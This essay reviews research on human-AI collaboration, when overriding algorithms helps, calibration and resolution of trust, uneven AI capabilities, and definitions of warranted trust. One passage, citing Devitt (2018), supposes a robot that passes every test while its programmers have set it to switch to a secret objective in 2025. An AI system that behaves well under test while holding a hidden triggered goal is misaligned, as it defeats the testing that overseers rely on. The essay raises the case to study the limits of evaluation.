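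The parallel formula also requires someone or something to recognise the right answer. That is easy when one party raises an alarm that the other can confirm, but harder when a doctor and a machine offer different diagnoses. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time and the machine 85%, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. They then disagree in 22% of cases, with the doctor right in 13.5% of all cases and the machine right in 8.5%. If the doctor always keeps her own answer, her accuracy stays at 90%. To reach the formula's 98.5%, she would have to settle every disagreement correctly.

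*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related mistake, counting the same evidence twice. A physician reads a test result and then receives a recommendation from an AI that has already used that result. If she treats the recommendation as fresh evidence, she becomes too confident. In the paper's model, a person who makes this mistake still benefits from the AI when the two have mostly different information. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse. With high overlap, it is never best for the AI to advise her. She should decide alone if the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone if it is strong. These results come from theory, not from measurements of real physicians, but they give a good reason to ask what information a machine has that its user lacks.

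### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of the earlier evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23).

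The average hides a split. When the human was better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
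| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the person's and the machine's errors were independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. So there was plenty to gain on both tasks, but people achieved that gain only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. That is plausible, but their analysis does not test it directly.

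Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The negative figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The human audits of the agents' work were also small. Still, the same pattern appeared in an almost entirely new set of studies, so the earlier result is unlikely to be due only to clumsy older systems. Human-AI pairs did better when they divided the work into parts, though the studies that did this may have differed in other ways too.

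In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) show that combining human and AI answers can add little accuracy. They collected answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online, on questions that covered factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, compared with the 15% to 16% expected if their errors had been independent. When Xu and colleagues used each side's stated confidence to choose between the answers, accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was often about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was little help in identifying the questions where people could correct it. Experts might well have had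 more to add than these participants.

The strongest recent counter-evidence comes from a study in which people could talk with the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. People who talked with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right only 39% of the time alone, but it still raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

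Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not reply. On every question where the AI was wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice captured only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always picking the right side. The human-AI pairs still beat both the people and the AI on average, but on the logical-reasoning task this advantage did not extend beyond the questions in the experiment. Conversation may help because a person can question an answer, ask for the working and correct a misunderstanding. But the two experiments used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one would leave fewer errors for people to catch.

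Medical studies are mixed in a similar way. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who used a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who did not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way were right 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the pairs was not statistically significant. The procedure clearly helped the clinicians, but there is no sign that their input made the AI more accurate.

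Pooling independent opinions looks more promising. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) reports that mixed groups of physicians and language models diagnosed over 2,000 written cases more accurately than individual physicians, individual models, all-physician groups, and all-model groups.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a way to keep opinions independent. A human and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second human decides if they disagree. If the humans are right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, with all errors independent, this procedure would be right in about 96% of cases. Berger and colleagues simulated it with data from ten earlier studies, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage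 points, but it needed the second human in 22% to 49% of cases.

The reason is that people seldom changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them, they took its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This caution limited their gains because disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong only 13%. On these averages, advice raised people's accuracy by about 4.5 points, whereas always following the AI would have raised it by about 8. The tie-breaking procedure also gains about 8 points by the same arithmetic, so it improves considerably on advice, but on average it may be no more accurate than the AI alone.

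### When the machine is better than its overseer

An override helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the machine in the cases she chooses to override. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and its overseer 75%, with two possible answers and independent errors. They disagree in 30% of cases. The machine is right in 22.5% of all cases and the overseer in 7.5%, so if she overrides whenever she disagrees, she adds three errors for each one she corrects, and the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. When errors are independent, overriding at every disagreement improves accuracy only if the overseer is more reliable than the machine.

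People in experiments have lost accuracy by rejecting advice from a reliable model. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time, but would have reached about 89% by accepting all of its advice. Information about the model's accuracy and confidence did not close the gap.

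Job experience doesn't guarantee better overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, according to the working paper, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A ban on overrides would therefore have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

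The judges who outperformed the algorithm may have made better use of information it lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes evidence for this, though it is only suggestive because the sample had just 62 judges. Adding information to a statistical model made it better at predicting the decisions of the judges who outperformed the algorithm, but worse at predicting those of the others.

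College advisers are a clearer example of people knowing things that a machine does not. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) covers advisers who met students regularly and learned about their interests, personalities and struggles, while the algorithm had only administrative records. The researchers tested whether the advisers' choices of whom to help were related to how students later fared, after accounting for all the information available to the algorithm, and found evidence that the advisers had useful knowledge of their own. An adviser who knows that a student's parent has just died has a good reason to override a reassuring prediction, and a much stronger one than an adviser who merely feels differently about the same records the algorithm used.

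Managers could also limit how often people override an algorithm. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models a caseworker who assigns people to housing programmes and may override the algorithm only a set number of times. If most overrides would achieve little and a few would achieve a great deal, she should save hers for those few, such as a case where a different placement would avert an immediate danger. But this caseworker can see how much each override would achieve, which most of the bail judges apparently could not. For people like them, a limit would reduce the number of harmful overrides without improving the ones that remain.

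## Why one reliability figure is not enough

A caseworker with a few overrides to spend needs to know where the algorithm is likely to be wrong, and its overall accuracy doesn't tell her. An example with just two conditions shows how much an overall figure can hide. A drone inspects roofs for damage. It is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in rain, and it rains on 20% of jobs. A human inspector is right 90% of the time in any weather. The drone's overall reliability is

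0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.924

A user who trusts the drone at 92.4% is calibrated on average, but her level of trust is wrong on every job. She trusts it 5.6 points too little in clear weather and 22.4 points too much in rain. The two errors cancel out because clear days are four times as common as rainy ones.

If the drone and the inspector cost the same to send, the user should choose whichever is more likely to be right. Since 92.4% is more than 90%, she always sends the drone and gets 924 correct inspections in 1,000. A user who knows both figures sends the drone in clear weather and the inspector in rain:

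0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.964

Errors fall from 76 to 36 per 1,000 jobs, although neither the drone nor the inspector has improved. If the inspector is instead right 95% of the time, the single figure leads to the opposite mistake. The first user never sends the drone and gets 950 correct inspections, while the second still sends it in clear weather and gets 974.

The 92.4% also depends on the local climate. At a site where it rains on 60% of jobs, the same drone is right only 81.2% of the time. Once it rains on more than about 29% of jobs, always sending the drone is worse than always sending the original inspector. A user who moves to the wetter site and still expects 92.4% will overtrust the drone on average across all jobs there. Users who know the drone's accuracy in rain and in dry weather can avoid this by checking the weather before each job.

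### Resolution and specificity

Resolution is how strongly trust changes when capability changes, whereas calibration is about the level of trust. Lee and See describe resolution as poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. For example, a user might trust the drone at 93% in clear weather and 91% in rain. Her average trust is almost exactly right and falls at the right moments, but it falls by only two points when reliability falls by 28. She still expects the drone to beat the inspector in rain, so she makes the same decisions as the user with one figure.

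Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Another user trusts the drone at 80% in clear weather and 52% in rain. He has the difference between the two conditions right, but both figures are 18 points too low, so he never sends the drone.

A person's trust has high functional specificity when it reflects what each function or mode of a system can do, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment and between situations. Suppose the drone also measures roofs by radar, which is more accurate than its damage reports and works equally well in rain. One inspector knows that the measurements are better than the damage reports but trusts the reports as much in a downpour as in sunshine, so he has functional specificity without temporal specificity. His colleague has only temporal specificity, because she grounds the drone whenever it rains,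 even for jobs that need only the radar. Their manager may lack both and still have good resolution between systems, if she correctly rates three makes of drone at 75%, 85% and 95% but does not know that all of them do worse in rain.

Railway signallers' trust in automation can depend on the situation. *Understanding Is Key* reports that their overall trust in ARS, a system that sets train routes automatically, was neutral. They all agreed that it worked well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. The neutral rating would therefore poorly predict what any of them would do on a given day. The study suggests that signallers may learn when to trust ARS and take manual control the rest of the time. Their trust would then be accurate, but the system would still help them least when they had the most work.

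Lee and See report that some people's trust changes substantially with a system's capability, while other people's changes relatively little. Surprisingly, in one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Their explanation, which they present only as a possibility for further research, is that people who are generally more trusting may be better at adjusting their trust.

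### The forecaster who always gives the same answer

Weather forecasters can also be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains after 20% of her forecasts. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of forecasts like these. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

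BS = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. To see why a forecaster scores well or badly, group together all the forecasts that state the same probability. Let wₖ be the share of forecasts in group k, fₖ the probability stated in that group, ōₖ how often the event then happened, and ō how often it happened overall. The score then splits into three parts:

BS = Σ wₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − Σ wₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

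In words, the Brier score is calibration error, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. Calibration error is the gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. Resolution is how far her forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it isn't. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so she can't change it. (Statisticians often call the first part "reliability", which has nothing to do with the reliability of a machine.)

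A user's trust in the drone can serve as a forecast that the drone will be right. Uncertainty is then 0.924 × 0.076 = 0.0702 for every user. The last column below assumes users send the drone whenever their trust in it exceeds 90%, the inspector's accuracy.

| Trust in clear weather | Trust in rain | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Correct per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
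| 0.924 | 0.924 | 0 | 0 | 0.0702 | 924 |
| 0.98 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0577 | 964 |
| 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.0108 | 0.0125 | 0.0685 | 924 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.0324 | 0.0125 | 0.0901 | 900 |

The user who trusts the drone at 80% and 52% has the worst score, but his mistake is the easiest to correct. If he learns that the drone is right 92.4% of the time overall, he can see that his average is 18 points too low and raise both figures by 18 points, which would make them both correct. The user with one figure would learn nothing from the same record, because it matches what she already believes.

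The table also shows that forecasters and Lee and See use "resolution" differently. Under the Brier score, the user who trusts the drone at 93% and 91% receives full credit for resolution because she separates wet jobs from dry ones. The small size of her adjustment counts as calibration error, whereas Lee and See would call it poor resolution. Lee and See's usage seems more helpful for describing people, but anyone comparing studies should check which meaning each study uses.

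The same distinction applies to an AI model's confidence in its own answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong. In one example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct answers.

### Why people make one overall judgement

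Judging a system as a whole takes much less effort than judging each function in each situation. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully, and that trusting each function separately may require specific information about each one. A drone owner who receives only a monthly accuracy figure can't tell from it how rain affects the drone's accuracy.

People also seem to expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected this even after seeing evidence to the contrary. The expectation may come from experience with people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants used an agent's performance on one task to predict its performance on another, and they did well when the agent was a human but badly when it was a language model.

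When people have what researchers call system-wide trust, a fault in one part of a system can damage their trust in parts that work perfectly. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated features.

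In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. The participants appeared to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability. If one aid is always right and the other is right 70% of the time, that estimate would be about 85%, which can lead people to undertrust the first aid and overtrust the second.

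The faulty aid was half of the two-gauge system, so the effect might not have held in a larger one. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reviews later experiments that found the effect with four gauges and with eight. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms from the faulty aid damaged trust in the other aids more than missed faults did.

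*Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2023) reports the most informative experiment. About 160 people supervised four simulated drones that identified targets in images. They could accept a drone's answer or look at the image first. For half of them, all four drones were always right. For the rest, three drones were always right and one was right 70% of the time. The researchers told about half the people in each group how accurate each drone was.

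de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, reproduce the results. Informed participants trusted the faulty drone much less than the other three, so their trust was partly specific. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more often, than informed participants did when all four drones were perfect. They spent longer on each check too. Both differences were highly significant (F(3, 234) = 56.1 for trust and 16.3 for how often they checked). Those tests also include the faulty drone, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the perfect ones.

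Uninformed participants showed no significant differences in trust. They generally checked more than informed participants, and whether one drone was faulty did not significantly affect how often they checked. Information about each drone therefore helped people tell the drones apart, but some of their distrust of the faulty one still spread to the rest. Extra checks of a perfect drone were wasted in the experiment but might be sensible outside a laboratory, since a buyer who finds that one of four drones is wrong 30% of the time has good reason to doubt the supplier's claims about the other three.

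The same doubt applies to the two surveys that Rice and colleagues ran themselves. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the aircraft's other automated devices, including the autopilot, the flaps and the landing gear. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light reduced their trust in unrelated devices such as the anti-lock brakes. This loss of trust may have been reasonable, although Rice and colleagues treat it as an effect that people "succumb to". An airline that can't maintain its oxygen masks may not maintain its flaps well either, and the participants had no other information about the flaps. The gauge and drone experiments are better evidence of a mistake, because the researchers in those experiments knew that the other components worked.

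### How uneven current AI models are

The drone's user can easily tell when to distrust it, because the rain is visible. Users of AI models often have no such sign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these models' capabilities "jagged" because the models excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how users experience this problem when a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a plausible but wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The paper argues that a model's usefulness depends both on its average quality and on whether users can find out where it is reliable.

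Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this unevenness in 18 recent models. (This is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not the Kelly of the EUROCONTROL guidelines.) They wrote 136 sets of four simple questions. The questions in each set tested the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different picture layout. One question asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. Each model tried every question six times, and the researchers calculated from the results how likely the model was to answer all four questions in a set correctly four times in a row.

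The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they had only an 85.8% chance of getting all 16 tries in a set right. Small differences in single-try accuracy also came with large differences in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and Claude Opus 5.5 on 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 points. Their chances of getting all 16 tries right were 92.4% and 63.0%, a gap of 29.4 points.

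Some drop is inevitable, because 16 tries give a model more chances to fail than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each try, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it answered nearly every question either correctly every time or wrongly every time, so its reliability on a particular question was almost never close to its average.

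Testing similar questions is a poor way to find the ones a model gets wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5% chance of getting a whole set of four similar questions right, compared with 77.4% if failing one question had no bearing on the other three. For each of the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the sets with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, while the other three caused very few errors.

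The researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong at least once, so these error rates don't apply to everyday use. That choice also removed the sets that every model finds easy, which may have made failures on similar questions look less connected than they are. Though uneven, the best models were more accurate overall than individual people working without tools. Those people correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions from which the researchers developed the sets, even after the researchers had removed questions that more than one person in four got wrong.

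Broad categories are more useful than similar questions for predicting where a model will fail. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of getting a whole set right was 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but 69.9% in vision. When the researchers reduced the setting that controls how long the model reasons from high to low, the mathematics figure fell to 55.1%, while the vision figure fell only to 66.8%. A user who wants functional specificity therefore has to know both the task and the model's reasoning setting.

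### Can users predict which tasks will fail?

Users can be misled if they expect a model to struggle with the same tasks they do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of task, so models tended to do worse on the types that people found easier. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the tasks the models did worst. Kelly and colleagues picked questions to expose the weaknesses of models, so the correlation is probably less negative across ordinary tasks. But a user who checks only what looks difficult to her would still miss many of these errors.

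Many users probably rely on their own sense of difficulty. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people applied human ideas of difficulty to a language model, even though those ideas didn't fit. Reading the answer doesn't necessarily help. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and couldn't judge from the models' standard explanations how likely an answer was to be right.

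In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care if an AI's errors fall on easy or hard tasks. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

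People therefore bid only slightly less when the tool made more errors. Their bids fell by six cents. Someone who expected the tool to keep up its record, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20. This looks like poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, although participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. The weak response to where the errors fell is harder to interpret. The tool's overall error rate was the same whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams, so similar average bids could be sensible. To show whether people had learned where the tool fails, the researchers would need to compare each person's bids on easy and hard diagrams.

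### Checking in proportion to the task and the tool

Someone who knows where a system fails can focus her checks there. Suppose a supervisor has time to recheck 200 of every 1,000 drone inspections and catches every error in the ones she rechecks. The drone makes 16 errors on the 800 dry jobs and 60 on the 200 wet ones. She will find about 15 errors if she chooses jobs at random, and 60 if she rechecks the wet jobs.

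American lawyers have a professional duty to check AI output, and in 2024 the American Bar Association advised that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeals court, equates this dependence with Lee and See's functional specificity. He argues that one reliability figure for a whole tool can't satisfy the duty, because a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at the task in front of her.

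The available figures are much coarser than that. Williams cites one study in which general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58% to 82% of questions about case law, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. These figures are good reasons to be careful, but a lawyer can't use them to decide whether to spend her next hour on the quotations or on the argument. Her own experience may also mislead her. The Bar Association allows less checking when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool successfully to summarise short documents and now uses it for a different task, drafting arguments from many long ones.

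The kind of error matters as much as the rate. A lawyer can look up every case that a draft cites, so she can catch nearly all the invented ones. To find a missing case, she would have to do the research again, because nothing in the draft points to what the tool left out. A tool that rarely invents cases but often misses important ones may therefore make more work for her than a tool with the opposite faults. Automatic checkers don't remove the problem. In one test that Williams describes, the checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

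Lawyers also need to know when a reliability figure was measured. Developers update their models, so last year's error rate may no longer apply. The law changes too, so even an unchanged tool can start giving wrong answers as soon as a court overrules a case.

New York's court system distinguishes between tasks, but only broadly. Its policy for judges and staff treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal writing and research, and translation and transcription tools as less sensitive. This is cruder than a set of error rates, but better than one verdict on all AI. A general instruction to verify everything is weaker. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, yet one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. He blames the policy because it didn't specify how much checking the tool and the task required.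 That may be part of the explanation, but the lawyer may also have ignored the policy.

Williams also claims that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each one is unique, but this goes too far. Every patient is unique too, and doctors still use error rates for diagnostic tests. His own list of what lawyers need starts with failure rates for each task, which researchers can estimate by testing a tool on many similar documents.

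Dividing the tasks too finely leaves too few in each group to measure reliability well. A record of 1,000 drone jobs includes about 200 in rain, which is enough to estimate the drone's reliability in rain to within about six percentage points. If the owner also divides the jobs by wind, light and type of roof until each group contains only ten, the margin grows to nearly 30 points and the figures are almost useless. She should separate two conditions only if the result could change what she does. Rain matters to her because it lowers the drone's reliability from well above the inspector's 90% to well below it. By the same test, a lawyer needs separate error rates for finding cases and for summarising documents if she would check one more closely than the other, but not for two kinds of summary that she would read in full anyway.

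## When trust matches reliability for the wrong reasons

Suppose the drone's owner now has an accurate figure for every condition that affects her decisions, so her trust equals the drone's reliability in rain, in clear weather and at each site. Many researchers would call her trust appropriate and see nothing left to correct. The argument for that view has three steps:

1. Trust is appropriate if it is accurate, however the person came by it.
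2. A system deserves trust equal to its reliability, so trust is accurate when the two are equal.
3. People use systems well when their trust is appropriate, so designers, trainers and regulators should aim to make trust match reliability.

Each step is open to a serious objection.

### A match can be luck

Suppose two people buy the same inspection drone, which is right 95% of the time, and both trust it at 95%. One trusts it because she has read the results of an independent trial, the other because he likes the logo. Both are perfectly calibrated, and they get equally good inspections as long as the drone's reliability stays the same. Then a software update cuts its reliability to 70%. The first owner reads the results of the next trial and lowers her trust to 70%, but the second keeps his at 95% because he still likes the logo.

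Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, would call the first owner's trust warranted and the second's unwarranted. They define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better-looking interfaces, but the interface doesn't make the model's predictions better. They cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

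The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure a user's trust, change how well the system really works, and measure the trust again. They can handicap the system, improve it or replace it with one that is always right. The more the user's trust changes, the more of it was warranted. In the example, the first owner's trust falls by 25 points and the second's doesn't fall at all.

Warranted trust resembles resolution, but it also requires that the system's reliability cause the trust. Suppose a buyer judges ten drones by their looks, and the better-funded makers produce drones that both look and work better. His trust will rise and fall with reliability across the ten, so his resolution is good, but none of his trust is warranted. A researcher could show this by changing a drone's software to make it less reliable, leaving its casing alone, and finding that the buyer trusts it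 just as much.

The definition requires trust to change but doesn't specify the direction. Suppose a fault makes a smoke detector go off more often, and its owner takes the extra alarms as a sign that it detects smoke better. His trust rises because the detector got worse, and the definition, read literally, counts that trust as warranted. The definition should therefore also require trust to move in the same direction as trustworthiness.

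Users also need a way to notice the change. When the Royal Majesty's receiver lost its satellite signal, the officers' trust apparently did not change. That doesn't prove their trust was unwarranted, since the receiver's good record may have caused it and they had missed the small warning on the display. The definition allows for such cases because it requires only that some change in the system could in theory change the user's trust. An experimenter has to specify what users can see and how long they have to react.

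A logo can also be good evidence. Suppose a maker puts its logo only on drones that pass a strict test. A worse drone would lose the logo and the second owner would trust it less, so the drone's quality does cause his trust. People trust engineers in a similar way. According to Lee and See, that trust comes from the profession's education and regulation, not from the ability of any one engineer. Jacovi and colleagues don't apply their definition to trust in a developer, which they treat as trust between people, but it still seems useful to ask whether the logo would disappear if the product got worse.

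Researchers' definitions disagree about the owner who likes the logo. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022 and collected their definitions, along with some older ones. Here is how six of them apply to his trust before the update:

| Trust is appropriate, warranted or well placed if | Does his trust qualify? |
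|---|---|
| it matches the system's reliability | Yes |
| it matches the system's actual trustworthiness | Yes, if the drone has no other failings |
| the person uses correct outputs and rejects wrong ones | On 95% of jobs, if he accepts every output |
| the person has a justified belief that the system has suitable dispositions | Only if the logo is good evidence |
| the system's trustworthiness causes it | Only if a worse drone would lose the logo |
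| the person understands what is proposed and can refuse it | No, because he doesn't understand the drone |

The third definition describes reliance rather than trust. Even the word "warranted" can mislead readers, because one paper in the review uses it to mean only that what a user thinks a system can do matches what it can do.

Philosophers have separate words for the two ways trust can be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust well-grounded if the trusted person is trustworthy, and justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. The owner who likes the logo has well-grounded trust that isn't justified. If someone studies a careful trial and then buys a drone with a hidden defect, their trust is justified but not well-grounded.

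The best defence of the first step is that a lucky match between trust and reliability does no harm while it lasts. Mehrotra and colleagues accept that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, and before the update the two owners make the same decisions with the same results. But anyone who wants to know whether a user's trust will still match the system's reliability after the next update must know what caused it. Developers update AI models often, so a lucky match may not last long.

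### What a perfect record leaves out

A system's record covers how it has performed, but not how it works or why its designers built it. Lee and See call these three grounds for trust performance, process and purpose, and they sorted the grounds named in 14 earlier works under these headings. For example, they put the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues look for in people under performance, process and purpose respectively.

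People use each ground to draw conclusions about the others. An owner who watches her drone for a month may work out how it finds damage, and someone who knows this can predict how it will do on an unfamiliar type of roof. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and fragile when it rests on one. But stable trust can be inaccurate. An owner who firmly believes in the maker's good intentions may keep trusting a drone that has started to fail.

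Suppose a drone has inspected 1,000 roofs for holes without a mistake. If those roofs are a random sample of the ones it will inspect, its owner can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of error-free jobs.) But suppose the drone detects holes by looking for the blue tarpaulins that people in this town put over them. In a town where nobody uses tarpaulins, it would miss nearly every hole. Its record doesn't reveal the problem, because every hole so far has had a tarpaulin. An engineer who examined how the drone works might have found the fault quickly.

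A system's purpose can also make its perfect record a poor reason to trust it. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, imagines a robot that passes every test regulators can design, in hundreds of real situations and thousands of simulated ones. But its malevolent programmers have set it to switch to a secret objective in 2025.

The example adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone can't settle whether emeralds first examined later will be green or blue. Similarly, the robot's record fits "it does its job" and "it does its job until 2025" equally well. More tests of its behaviour before 2025 wouldn't help, but someone who inspected the program or investigated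 the programmers might find out which is true.

A defender of the second step can reply that reliability always refers to a stated task under stated conditions. In the town without tarpaulins, the drone's reliability at finding holes is close to zero, and the robot's reliability is low after 2025. Trust that matched those figures would be appropriate. On this view, process and purpose are evidence of how reliable a system will be in conditions where nobody has tested it. That seems right, but it makes the definition harder to use, because often nobody knows the figure that trust should match.

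A system can do its main task well and still fail in other ways. A satnav could find the quickest route every time and also sell a record of the driver's movements. Jacovi and colleagues deal with such cases by treating all trust in AI as trust that the system will keep a particular "contract", which might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. A system can keep one contract and break another, so reliability here means the chance that it keeps the contract in question, and trust should match that chance.

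The second step therefore largely holds, provided that people can specify what they want. Fairness, for instance, has several formal measures, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy them all. Two people who ask for a fair system may therefore want different things. Researchers have also concentrated on the contract that is easiest to specify. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 38% of the papers they reviewed treated appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual ability. They want more work on the machine equivalents of integrity and benevolence.

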